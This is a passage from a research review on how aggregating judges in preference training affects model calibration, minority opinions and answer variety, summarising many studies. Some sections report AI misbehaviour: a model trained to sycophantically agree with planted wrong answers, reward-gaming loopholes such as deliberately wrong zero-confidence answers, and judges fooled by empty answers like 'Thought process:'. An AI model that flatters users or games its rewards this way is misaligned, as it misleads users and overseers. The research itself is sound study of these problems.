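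$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because people disagree. The model trained on the majority label has an expected error of 0.40, while the model trained on the votes has 0.24, the lowest possible.

A model has to generalise to a new comment from many similar ones, and small panels don't always give similar comments the same label. Suppose opinion is split 60/40 on whether each of many similar comments is offensive, and a new set of independent judges labels each one. The table shows the share of training labels that are "offensive", which is also the probability that a well-fitted model would learn.

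| Judges per comment | Majority label | Unanimous labels only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | 68% | 88% |
| 9 | 73% | 97% |

Larger panels make the model more certain even though opinion hasn't changed, and dropping contested comments increases its certainty much faster. On a factual question, the extra certainty would be justified if each judge were right 60% of the time and the judges' errors were independent. Model judges' errors are rarely independent, however.

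*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested the effect of single labels using HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on nearly half of the training posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive.

The researchers trained three classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller language model than those behind today's chatbots. The first learned from majority labels, and the second from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs. The final column covers only posts where the dispute was between "hateful" and "offensive".

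| Training labels | Accuracy, undisputed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Vote shares | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate annotators | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Learning from vote shares lowered the classifier's confidence in its errors by about six points, with almost no loss of accuracy. Using separate outputs lowered confidence much further, but accuracy on disputed posts that the majority had called offensive fell from 45% to 25%.

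The last column only partly measures calibration, because a model that was unsure about everything would also have low confidence in its errors. "Wrong" here means different from the majority label. For each post in that column, one of the three annotators had disagreed with the other two, so some of these errors must match the dissenter's label.

Muhumuza and colleagues tested one dataset and one kind of model, and they only hypothesise that reward models have the same problem. With three annotators per post, they can't rule out that some dissenters misread the post. However, the annotators also highlighted the words behind their decisions, and in 73% of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels, the highlighted words overlapped substantially.

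### Do judges prefer a confident tone?

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) gave reward models two copies of the same answer. One copy ended with a confidence score between 7 and 10, and the other with a score between 0 and 3. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as the worse of a pair.

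They also found that models stated higher confidence after preference training, but this didn't always worsen calibration. When Llama 3 8B reasoned through GSM8K mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 55% to 74% and cut its calibration error from 0.44 to 0.26. Accuracy and calibration error add up to almost 1 both before and after training, which means the model stated near-total confidence in nearly every answer each time. The error fell only because more answers were right. Calibration error fell in nine of the twelve comparisons with this model. With Mistral 7B it rose more often than it fell, though only slightly.

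Model judges can also mark down answers that admit doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five models on checking answers against a reference, with and without added phrases such as "I'm not sure". Llama 3 8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers without these phrases and only 47.8% with them. Llama 3 70B's acceptance rate fell far less, from 94.8% to 91.8%, and human judges went by the content instead of the phrasing. Phrases expressing certainty also lowered the smaller model's acceptance rate, to 90.1%, so it was partly reacting to any comment on certainty.

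More recent reward models are still biased against answers that express uncertainty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge, adding an admission of uncertainty to some answers. All five significantly preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge, so a panel of these five would have the same bias. When the hedge was on the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average.

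Fein and colleagues could reduce the bias without retraining the reward models. They took pairs of answers that differed only in the hedge and calculated the average difference between a reward model's internal activations for the two versions. This gives a direction $p$, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from the activations $h$ for every new answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

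After this change, the reward models gave higher scores to direct answers on questions where they could identify the right answer, and to hedged answers on questions where they couldn't. Their accuracy on a general test of reward models didn't fall significantly.

Some judges also seem to favour other kinds of caution. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines GPT-4V's ratings of answers to questions about images. In pairs of answers of similar length, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. The most common was "suggests", which may express an inference from a picture ("the coats suggest winter") rather than doubt. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and model judges both favour vague answers more than people do.

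These results are compatible if judges penalise open admissions of uncertainty but reward noncommittal wording. A model trained on such preferences could become vaguer without becoming better calibrated.

A written rubric can tell judges to reward appropriate hedging. Fein and colleagues propose an order of preference that would work as one. It ranks direct correct answers first, then hedged correct answers, then hedged wrong answers, and direct wrong answers last. Judges need to know which answers are correct to use it. A rubric that rewarded all hedging would teach the model to hedge everything.

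Some evidence, from experiments with prompts rather than judges, suggests that incentives of this kind affect how models answer. Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, varied the wording of prompts to the open model GPT-OSS-20B. Prompts that praised caution led to more hedging and fewer confident errors, while prompts that praised competence led to shorter, riskier answers.

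### When repeated answers always agree

A common way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times. If eight of ten answers agree, the estimate is 80%. Narrowing the range of a model's answers can make this method unreliable, even if the model never says how sure it is.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones. On each easy question, 90% of its samples agree, and the most common answer is right 90 times out of 100. On each hard question, half of its samples agree, and the most common answer is right 50 times out of 100. Agreement is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose training makes the model always give its most common answer. That answer is still right on 140 of the 200 questions, or 70%, but agreement is now 100% on every question, so the calibration error is 0.30. Agreement also no longer distinguishes the easy questions from the hard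 ones. The extreme case is the small model described earlier, which ended up answering "1" to nearly every mathematics problem.

Before a model is trained for chat, the level of agreement among its answers is a surprisingly good guide to whether they are correct. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, in more than 650 experiments on general knowledge and mathematics. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Models trained further for chat were often miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

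Nakkiran and colleagues explain the difference by what each kind of training penalises. Suppose a base model gives its most common answer 70% of the time on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Simply lowering that probability would improve its predictions of the training text, so pretraining tends to remove such mismatches. Training on rewards or preferences has no equivalent correction.

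Supervised fine-tuning rewards calibration because it uses the same kind of loss as pretraining. In one family of Mistral models, the fine-tuned version was better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO. But if a panel chose the training examples, the model's probabilities will reflect what the panel accepted.

Models can also be underconfident by this measure. When base models reasoned step by step through GSM8K problems, their most common answer was almost always right, even though it often appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

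*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured how often agreement between a model's answers becomes useless, using 790 questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions. On 40% of them, all ten answers sampled from a chat-trained model had the same meaning. Agreement gives all of these questions the same score, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The model's uncertainty about individual words still helped a little. It was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

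The size of the problem depends on the model and on how researchers judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Liu got the 40% figure by comparing word pairs, while comparing embeddings gave 79%. By the word-pair method, the share of questions whose answers all had the same meaning rose from 1.0% for the base version of Qwen3-14B to 28.5% for the chat version. In the Zephyr models, it was zero before training, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. In Tülu 3, it was 0.5% at the end of training. So heavy narrowing on factual questions is avoidable, although it is unclear which part of the training recipe is responsible for the difference.

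### A collapse that didn't happen

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) examines how rewarding a model for agreeing with wrong answers affects its calibration. Sahoo used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to agree with wrong answers planted in its prompts. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting and earned 0.2 for hedging, with a bonus of up to 0.5 for words that sounded certain. Sahoo then used 1,000 multiple-choice questions to compare this model with the untrained model and with a version fine-tuned on correct trivia answers.

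| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | 95% interval for the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075 to 0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081 to 0.130 |
| Rewarded for agreeing with errors | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082 to 0.135 |

The increase wasn't statistically significant compared with either the untrained model ($p=0.38$) or the fine-tuned one ($p=0.41$). Sahoo found no collapse, despite the paper's title, but describes the result as a trend in the expected direction. He suggests that the training was too weak, since the model already tended to correct planted errors before it. The bonus for certain-sounding words could also have changed the model's tone without affecting the confidence figures, which came from the probabilities of the options A to D.

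Rescaling the probabilities using 200 questions with known answers reduced the calibration error of all three models. The error fell to 0.042 for the model rewarded for agreeing with errors and to 0.060 for the untrained model. Rescaling is an easy fix when a model's confidence is generally too high, but it can't recover differences that have disappeared, as when every sampled answer is the same.

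### Scoring stated confidence against outcomes

Another remedy makes calibration part of the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$r = c-(q-c)^2$$

The subtracted term is the Brier score, the same squared error as in the 60/40 example. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average reward is $0.60-0.40=0.20$ when the model states 100% confidence and $0.60-0.24=0.36$ when it states 60%. Ordinary training for correctness gives an average reward of 0.60 whatever confidence the model states.

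If the reward measured only calibration, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. When the reward includes both correctness and calibration, that earns 0, while an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average if the model states its confidence accurately. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues show that this doesn't hold for every calibration penalty. Under the usual logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, which is less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake.

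They trained Qwen2.5-7B on a version of HotpotQA that withheld some of the evidence needed for two thirds of the questions, and separately on mathematics. The last column gives the HotpotQA-trained model's average result on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Mathematics calibration error | Calibration error on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
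| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness answered 63% of HotpotQA questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37, so its stated confidence was almost 100% every time. The calibration reward nearly eliminated this error on familiar questions but only about halved it on unfamiliar ones. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, reducing its calibration error on HotpotQA to 0.34.

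Calibrated confidence can also improve a consensus filter. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers and weighted each vote by its stated confidence, which gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote. RaRE, the method described earlier for combining two judges, also gives more weight to confident scores, but it doesn't check that confidence against outcomes.

### Calibrating the judge

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) calibrates the judge instead of the model it trains. The judge, built by the researchers' company FuturixAI, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. It considers the options "correct" and "incorrect" in both orders and averages the results to cancel any preference for the first option. A formula with two adjustable numbers then corrects the estimate. The researchers set those numbers with 1,024 answers they knew to be right or wrong,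 and kept them fixed during training.

Training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with this judge raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards. The judge's calibration error during training was 0.074. A judge built on the same model, but whose judgments were read in the usual way from its next-word probabilities, had an error of 0.141. Training with that judge raised accuracy to 75.5%, and the difference between the two trained models wasn't statistically significant.

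The judge's calibration didn't transfer fully to harder questions. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the model usually failed, the judge gave the model's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were right. They suggest recalibrating on about a hundred answers to hard problems that are already known to be right or wrong.

They measured the judge's calibration and the trained model's accuracy, but a calibrated judge doesn't guarantee a calibrated model. If the judge correctly gives one answer a 60% chance of being right and another 40%, training can still push the model towards always giving the first, just as it can with a narrow majority of raters.

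### Where no answer can be checked

Both remedies require answers already known to be right or wrong. The reward that Damani and colleagues use depends on whether each training answer was right, and the calibrated judge needs at least a sample of checked answers, preferably as hard as the ones it will score. For a short story, it isn't even clear what 80% confidence would mean.

The two methods that Leng and colleagues propose avoid the need for an answer key by using the reward model's own preferences. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on the better answer in each pair and low confidence on the worse one. The other scores each answer without its confidence statement, giving $\hat r$, and then adjusts that score:

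$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores. High confidence raises the reward for an answer that scores above average and lowers it for one that scores below. On the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA, this adjustment reduced Llama 3 8B's calibration error from 0.173 under ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.046, with slightly higher accuracy. But the adjustment is linear in $s$, so stating either 0 or 1 always gives the highest expected reward, whereas the expected Brier score is best when the stated confidence equals the true probability. Confidence trained in this way also depends on which answers the reward model scores highly, and those may not be the true ones.

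For a question of opinion, a developer could apply the Brier score to the vote of one person drawn at random. In the 60/40 example, the best confidence would be 60%, but this would be a forecast of how many people agree, and the developer would need to collect individual votes. Using a panel's majority verdict as the outcome would be cheaper, but it would teach the model to predict the panel's verdict. The best confidence would be 73% with nine independent judges drawn from the same divided population, and 100% if the panel always reached the same verdict. The model would then be perfectly calibrated about the panel's verdict but would overstate how many people agree.

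## Can judges be combined without discarding their disagreement?

Yes, developers can train one model to satisfy different judges with different answers, keep a separate reward model for each kind of taste, or choose openly whose judgments count. These methods need more information than an average score provides, and there is little evidence yet on how they handle stories or questions of opinion. Some other recent methods use disagreement only to compute a better single score, which doesn't protect minority tastes.

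### Crediting the best answer under each judge

Suppose two judges score three answers. A gets 1 from the first judge and 0 from the second, B gets 0 and 1, and the compromise C gets 0.6 from both. C has the highest mean, so a model trained to maximise the mean will always give C.

At Google DeepMind and New York University, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a different objective, which they call ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions). The model samples $n$ answers to a prompt, and training counts only the highest score that each judge $j$ gives to any of them:

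$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n}\,\mathbb{E}_{j}\Bigl[\max_{i}\, r_j(y_i)\Bigr]$$

Take two samples, and let the model give A and B with probability $p$ each and C otherwise. The first judge's best score is 1 if either sample is A, 0 if both are B, and 0.6 in the remaining cases. Its average is

$$1-(1-p)^2+0.6(1-2p) = 0.6+0.8p-p^2$$

and the second judge's average is the same. The maximum is at $p=0.4$, so the best model gives A 40% of the time, B 40% and C 20%. The objective is then 0.76, compared with 0.60 for always giving C.

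That 0.76 assumes that each judge can pick from two answers. Someone who sees only one answer gets an average score of 0.52, less than the compromise would have earned. GX-Chen and colleagues say that ROSA produces variety without sacrificing expected reward. Their theorems support this claim when each judge likes exactly one answer, but the claim fails once a good compromise exists. ROSA uses the compromise, C, more often when the judges score it higher. If both judges gave C 0.9, its share would be 80%, and at 0.5 or below it would be zero. Taking four samples instead of two cuts C's share in the original example from 20% to about 7%.

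During training, an answer earns credit under a judge only if that judge scores it highest, and the credit is its lead over the next-best answer. In the Mother's Day example, the handwritten letter leads the flowers by one point under each of the first two judges, and the pottery lesson leads by two points under the third. Averaged over the three judges, the letter and the pottery lesson each earn 0.67. The flowers earn nothing, although they had the highest mean score. The Father's Day answer also earns nothing, and it becomes rarer only as other answers become more common.

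The number of samples also determines how well ROSA protects small groups. Suppose the judges fall into groups of 60%, 30% and 10%, and each group likes only one kind of answer. The formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derive for the best model gives these shares:

| Samples per prompt | Answer liked by 60% | Answer liked by 30% | Answer liked by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 33% | 0% |
| 4 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
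| 8 | 41% | 35% | 24% |

With two samples, the smallest group gets nothing, and with eight it gets more than twice its share. A developer who wants the answers to match the population would have to tune the number of samples.

In a small experiment, one judge rewarded a model for producing numbers with the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and another rewarded it for producing numbers with the opposite parity. The two scores always cancelled out, so the model learned nothing from ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to give both kinds of answer.

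GX-Chen and colleagues then trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with four reward functions. Each gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer within its own range of lengths, from under 400 characters to over 4,000. Ordinary training mostly produced answers of 400 to 1,600 characters. ROSA produced answers in all four ranges and was just as accurate. However, length is a shallow kind of variety. In one example, the short answer worked out $(1+2i)6-3i$ in 196 characters. The long one took 4,245 characters and repeated the same calculation several times between remarks on the uses of complex numbers.

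In another test, eight judges each had a target answer to every problem, but only six, three or one of the judges had the correct answer. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than training on the mean, on the lowest score, or on the mean minus the standard deviation. Training on the lowest score could not work, because no answer can match eight targets that differ, so the comparison with the mean is more informative. All the language-model experiments used mathematics, so they don't show what ROSA would do with real judges who disagree about fiction or politics.

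The method adds a moderate amount of work. The Gemma runs used eight samples per prompt, which is ordinary for group-based training, but every judge has to score every sample and the developer has to keep the scores separate. Using far more samples than judges can slow learning, because an answer earns no credit when another sample is equally good.

### Reward models that vote as people do

ROSA needs a set of judges whose differences are worth preserving. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, build one from ordinary comparison data, using several people's votes on each pair of answers but no information about who cast them. They train $k$ reward models, give each a weight $\alpha_j$, and aim for

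$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\bigl[r_j(y_1)>r_j(y_2)\bigr] \approx \text{the share of people who prefer } y_1$$

on every pair, where the bracket counts 1 if reward model $j$ prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, models holding 70% of the weight should prefer it too.

A single reward model can only prefer one answer or the other, so its squared error on a pair with a 70–30 split is at least $0.3^2 = 0.09$. Two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 can reduce that error to zero. One model could also represent the split as a small difference in score, but training with a weak KL penalty would turn this into near-unanimity, as it does with a 51–49 split.

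Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of models, proportional in size to $1/\varepsilon$, is enough to reach an average squared error of $\varepsilon$, however many people voted. Finding a perfectly matched set is computationally intractable in general, so they add one model at a time, training each on the errors left by the earlier ones, and then readjust the weights.

Halpern and colleagues tested this on four datasets, three with human votes and one with scores from models. In many cases, two to four reward models together matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model could, even one that always identified the majority's favourite. Gains tapered off at around six models. The reward models also ranked answers differently from one another. But they didn't train language models on these rewards, which would mean fine-tuning a separate language model for each reward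 model. The developer could then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or draw a model at random according to the weights.

Matching votes on pairs doesn't guarantee that each group's favourite is preserved. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50. Every pair also splits 50–50 if half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the second. Anonymous comparison votes are identical in the two populations, so a developer who wants to preserve first choices has to ask people for them.

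### Protecting the worst-off group

If the developer knows which votes came from the same person, it is possible to look for groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with a fixed number of reward models, assign each user to the one that best predicts their choices, retrain each model on its users, and repeat. They then train one language model to maximise the average reward of whichever group $u$ is worst off, with the usual KL penalty:

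$$\max_\pi\; \min_u\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_u(y)\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In practice, each training step works on the group that currently has the lowest reward.

Their experiments show that a single reward model can serve a minority badly. When two groups with different tastes contributed equally, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times larger, its accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. The next table shows how often the trained model beat the original Tulu 2 7B, as judged by each group's preferences.

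| Training | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Single reward, groups equal | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 6 to 1 | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1% | 45.1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have trained the max-min model on equal groups, so the fairest comparison is with the second row, where its advantage is smaller. GPT-4 simulated the users and also judged the results on only 50 prompts. The two groups were distinct enough for the method to sort every user correctly, which is unlikely with real people.

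Max-min can also favour the compromise. In the example with A, B and C, always giving C scores 0.6 with each group, while an even mix of A and B scores 0.5. If one model must serve everyone, max-min therefore chooses C every time, as the mean does, whereas ROSA would choose it only 20% of the time. Max-min has one advantage over scoring each answer by its lowest score, because it averages over the model's answers before comparing groups. If C scored only 0.3 with each group, the lowest-score rule would still choose it, but max-min would choose the even mix.

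Choosing answers at random isn't enough to protect a minority either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) recommends drawing answers from a probability distribution that no other distribution beats on average in head-to-head votes. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey of voting theory that this lottery spreads its probability across answers when majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. But if one answer beats all the others, even by 51 to 49, the lottery always picks it.

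### Choosing who sits on the panel

The mix of annotators in a dataset often reflects who was available to label it. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduce a way to change that mix afterwards, for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. They train a model to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. A developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women with a given mix of backgrounds. The system repeatedly fills the seats with matching annotators, averages each jury's predicted labels, and takes the median of those averages.

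Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries this way. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as juries based on the dataset would have had, and using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier that gives everyone the same label. The choice of judges therefore affects the classifications, but this doesn't show that the new ones were better, because there is no agreed standard for whose view of toxicity should count.

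Jury learning still produces one verdict, and a minority on the jury can lose. But the developer can see who dissented, and the system can calculate the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision. Jury learning requires labels tied to individuals and, for most juries, personal details about them.

A language model can imitate an individual judge with much less data. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas. The experts' exact scores often agreed no better than chance. Hirota and colleagues gave model judges up to nine scored examples, either from the expert whose scores they were predicting or from other experts. The table shows how much the model judge's above-median ideas overlapped with the expert's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

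| Criterion | Examples from other experts | Examples from the same expert |
|---|---|---|
| Technical validity | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| User need | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Market size | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Specificity | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Competitive advantage | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Innovativeness | 0.76 | 0.72 |

Because each expert's own median set the cut-off, these gains reflect more than learning who is strict and who is lenient. They also suggest that much of the experts' disagreement was consistent, since a personalized judge could learn nothing from random disagreement. Pooled examples worked better only for innovativeness, which was also one of the criteria on which the experts agreed most, at least in language processing and materials chemistry. Pooling seems to work when people share a standard and otherwise to obscure their individual judgments.

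### Using disagreement to find one score

Two recent methods use disagreement between judges as information but have a different aim. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) starts from the probability that each judge assigns to every possible score. It combines these full distributions, whereas RaRE, the method described earlier for combining two judges, reduces them to an average and a confidence. A small network, trained on human scores, sets each judge's weight on each example. The system then takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities, sharpens the resulting distribution, and reports its average as the final score.

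With six small judges, JudgeMoE's rank correlation with human scores averaged 0.383 over ten test conditions, compared with 0.304 when all judges had equal weight. The best single judge in each condition averaged 0.341, but the difference between that and JudgeMoE wasn't statistically significant. Over 16 conditions, six of them added later, JudgeMoE beat the best single judge by 0.039 on average, which was significant. The weighting network takes little compute to run, but all six judges have to score every answer.

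The geometric mean can create a consensus that wasn't there. Suppose the only possible scores are 1, 3 and 5. One judge gives them probabilities of 80%, 19% and 1%, and another gives 1%, 19% and 80%. A plain average leaves the probability of a 3 at 19%. JudgeMoE's formula, with equal weights and its usual sharpening, raises it to 59%, because one judge nearly ruled out 5 and the other nearly ruled out 1. Even a distribution that preserved the split would end up as a single score of 3.

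CARE addresses the biases that judges share, which averaging can't remove. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, treat each judge's score as a mixture of true quality, hidden influences that affect several judges, such as a liking for long answers, and direct links between particular judges. They estimate these from the scores alone, without an answer key. In one version, they invert the table of covariances between the judges' scores and split the result into two parts:

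$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ is mostly zeros and records the direct links, while $L$ captures a few influences that many judges share. CARE treats the strongest influence in $L$ as quality and weights each judge by how closely it follows that influence.

On all six datasets with numerical scores, this version had a lower error than every rival method. The largest reduction that Zhao and colleagues highlight is 26.8%, compared with majority voting on the dataset UltraFeedback. Plain averaging also did much better than voting there, and CARE's error was only 9% lower than averaging's. One of CARE's two versions came first on five of six datasets with two-way choices. However, the better version varied by dataset, and a developer without an answer key wouldn't know which to use.

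CARE also resists some manipulation. When an answer consisted only of the words "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted it as correct 67% of the time and CARE never did. CARE helped less when the answer was the single word "Solution", lowering the acceptance rate from 56% to 37%.

Combining judges this way is useful for removing wrong answers, but it could make the loss of minority views worse. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest variation shared across judges, while biases are weaker or limited to some of them. A taste held by two judges out of ten fits their description of a bias, and a preference for familiar text shared by all ten could be mistaken for quality. When the assumption is doubtful, they suggest checking against a small set of human ratings, but the result then depends on who gave those ratings.

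### Selecting one answer or merging several

Another way to keep several judges' favourites is to merge them into one answer. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compares merging with selection on 42 tasks, from coding to fiction and ethics. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Then a panel of three other models chose the best one, the three writers voted, or Claude Sonnet merged all three into a new answer. Each method's score is how often its result beat a single answer from Claude Opus, with ties counted as half.

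| Method | Original judges | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Panel selects one | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Writers vote | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| One model merges all three | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The original judges had also made the selections, which inflated the first result, so the independent scores are more trustworthy. Selection still beat merging by a wide margin on those scores. Maryanskyy and colleagues think merging dilutes the best answer with weaker ones and can also make a text incoherent.

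The experiment covered only one round of merging by one model, and the Habermas Machine's results suggest that merging can work when combined with selection. The experiment also measured only quality. A merged answer to an ethics question might have covered more views than the winner, and the judges could have marked it down for being less decisive.

The panel could not select a better answer when the candidates were alike. When three copies of Claude Opus wrote the answers, the panel's choice scored 0.51, and independent judges called every comparison a tie.

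### Which disagreements should count?

Every method that preserves disagreement requires someone to decide which disagreements are legitimate. Moderators chose the makeup of their juries, and Chakraborty and colleagues chose the number of groups. Halpern and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree with most people unusually often, but such a model might represent a small community or a handful of careless raters. Gordon and colleagues argue that majority voting involves the same decision, but people don't notice it. That is a good reason to make the decision openly, but it doesn't settle which disagreements are legitimate.

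A judge's error can also look like a minority opinion. Suppose four of five judges recognise the right answer to a factual question, and the fifth prefers a wrong one. A majority vote would remove the error, but ROSA's best model would give the wrong answer 20% of the time if trained with two samples per prompt, and 45% of the time with eight. The mathematics experiment with faulty judges didn't go badly, perhaps because wrong targets that follow no pattern are hard for a model to learn. A judge with a consistent misconception would be more dangerous. ROSA therefore suits questions that have several acceptable answers, and a developer has to identify those questions first.

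Some rules are more vulnerable to deliberate manipulation than others. Under pairwise calibration, fake accounts that cast 5% of the votes can shift the target by at most five percentage points. Max-min trains for the worst-off group, regardless of its size. If coordinated accounts opposed whatever everyone else liked, the method could sort them into their own group, which would then steer the training because it was the worst off.

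For dangerous requests, one judge's objection may be reason enough to reject an answer. ROSA can reinforce a harmful answer if a single judge rewards it for being helpful, even when the other judges object. Halpern and colleagues accept that matching the population may be wrong for highly contested or sensitive topics, where a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer. But they warn that refusing too often makes a model less useful.

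A developer can give a safety check a veto without giving one to every judge. In ROSA's experiment with answer lengths, all four reward functions gave wrong answers zero, so length affected the reward only for correct answers. A safety check could work the same way, but someone would still have to decide how it should treat borderline cases, such as frank answers about drug use.

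## Can variety be kept while the consensus filter stays in place?

Variety can be kept, at least in part. A developer can give the panel more varied answers to judge, or reward answers that are both good and unusual. Some models trained with such rewards improved in both quality and variety. But if the panel still picks a single winner, much of the added variety can disappear. The training experiments below measured quality with a single reward model, fixed checks or an answer key, so applying their results to a panel is partly guesswork.

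### What the judges get to see

Song (2026) points out in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* that training acts only on sampled answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how much ordinary sampling leaves out.

They used two scales that Inglehart and Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which prioritise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which prioritise individual autonomy. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss", a traditional answer might draw on their faith, while a secular-rational one might say that healing takes time.

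The study surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each: two from opposite ends of a value scale, a balanced one, and a default answer from Llama 3.3 70B. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores leaned towards both secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's preference scores fell within the models' range. The main analysis excludes cases where people chose the Llama answer, so it may overstate the mismatch. The models' bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

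Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that when a model answered a prompt four separate times, at least one answer expressed traditional values in only 15% of cases, and survival values in 30%. They then asked for four answers at once and told the model that these should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of cases with at least one such answer rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although the prompt named neither. Reaching 60% for traditional values with separate answers would take about 23 of them, if each had the same chance of expressing those values.

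The candidate pool also affected how well models learned a value. Using prompts from the PRISM dataset, the researchers had a GPT-4o judge pick the candidate closest to one of the four values, then trained Llama models on its choices. With ordinary pools, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original models only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With negatively correlated answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models won about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

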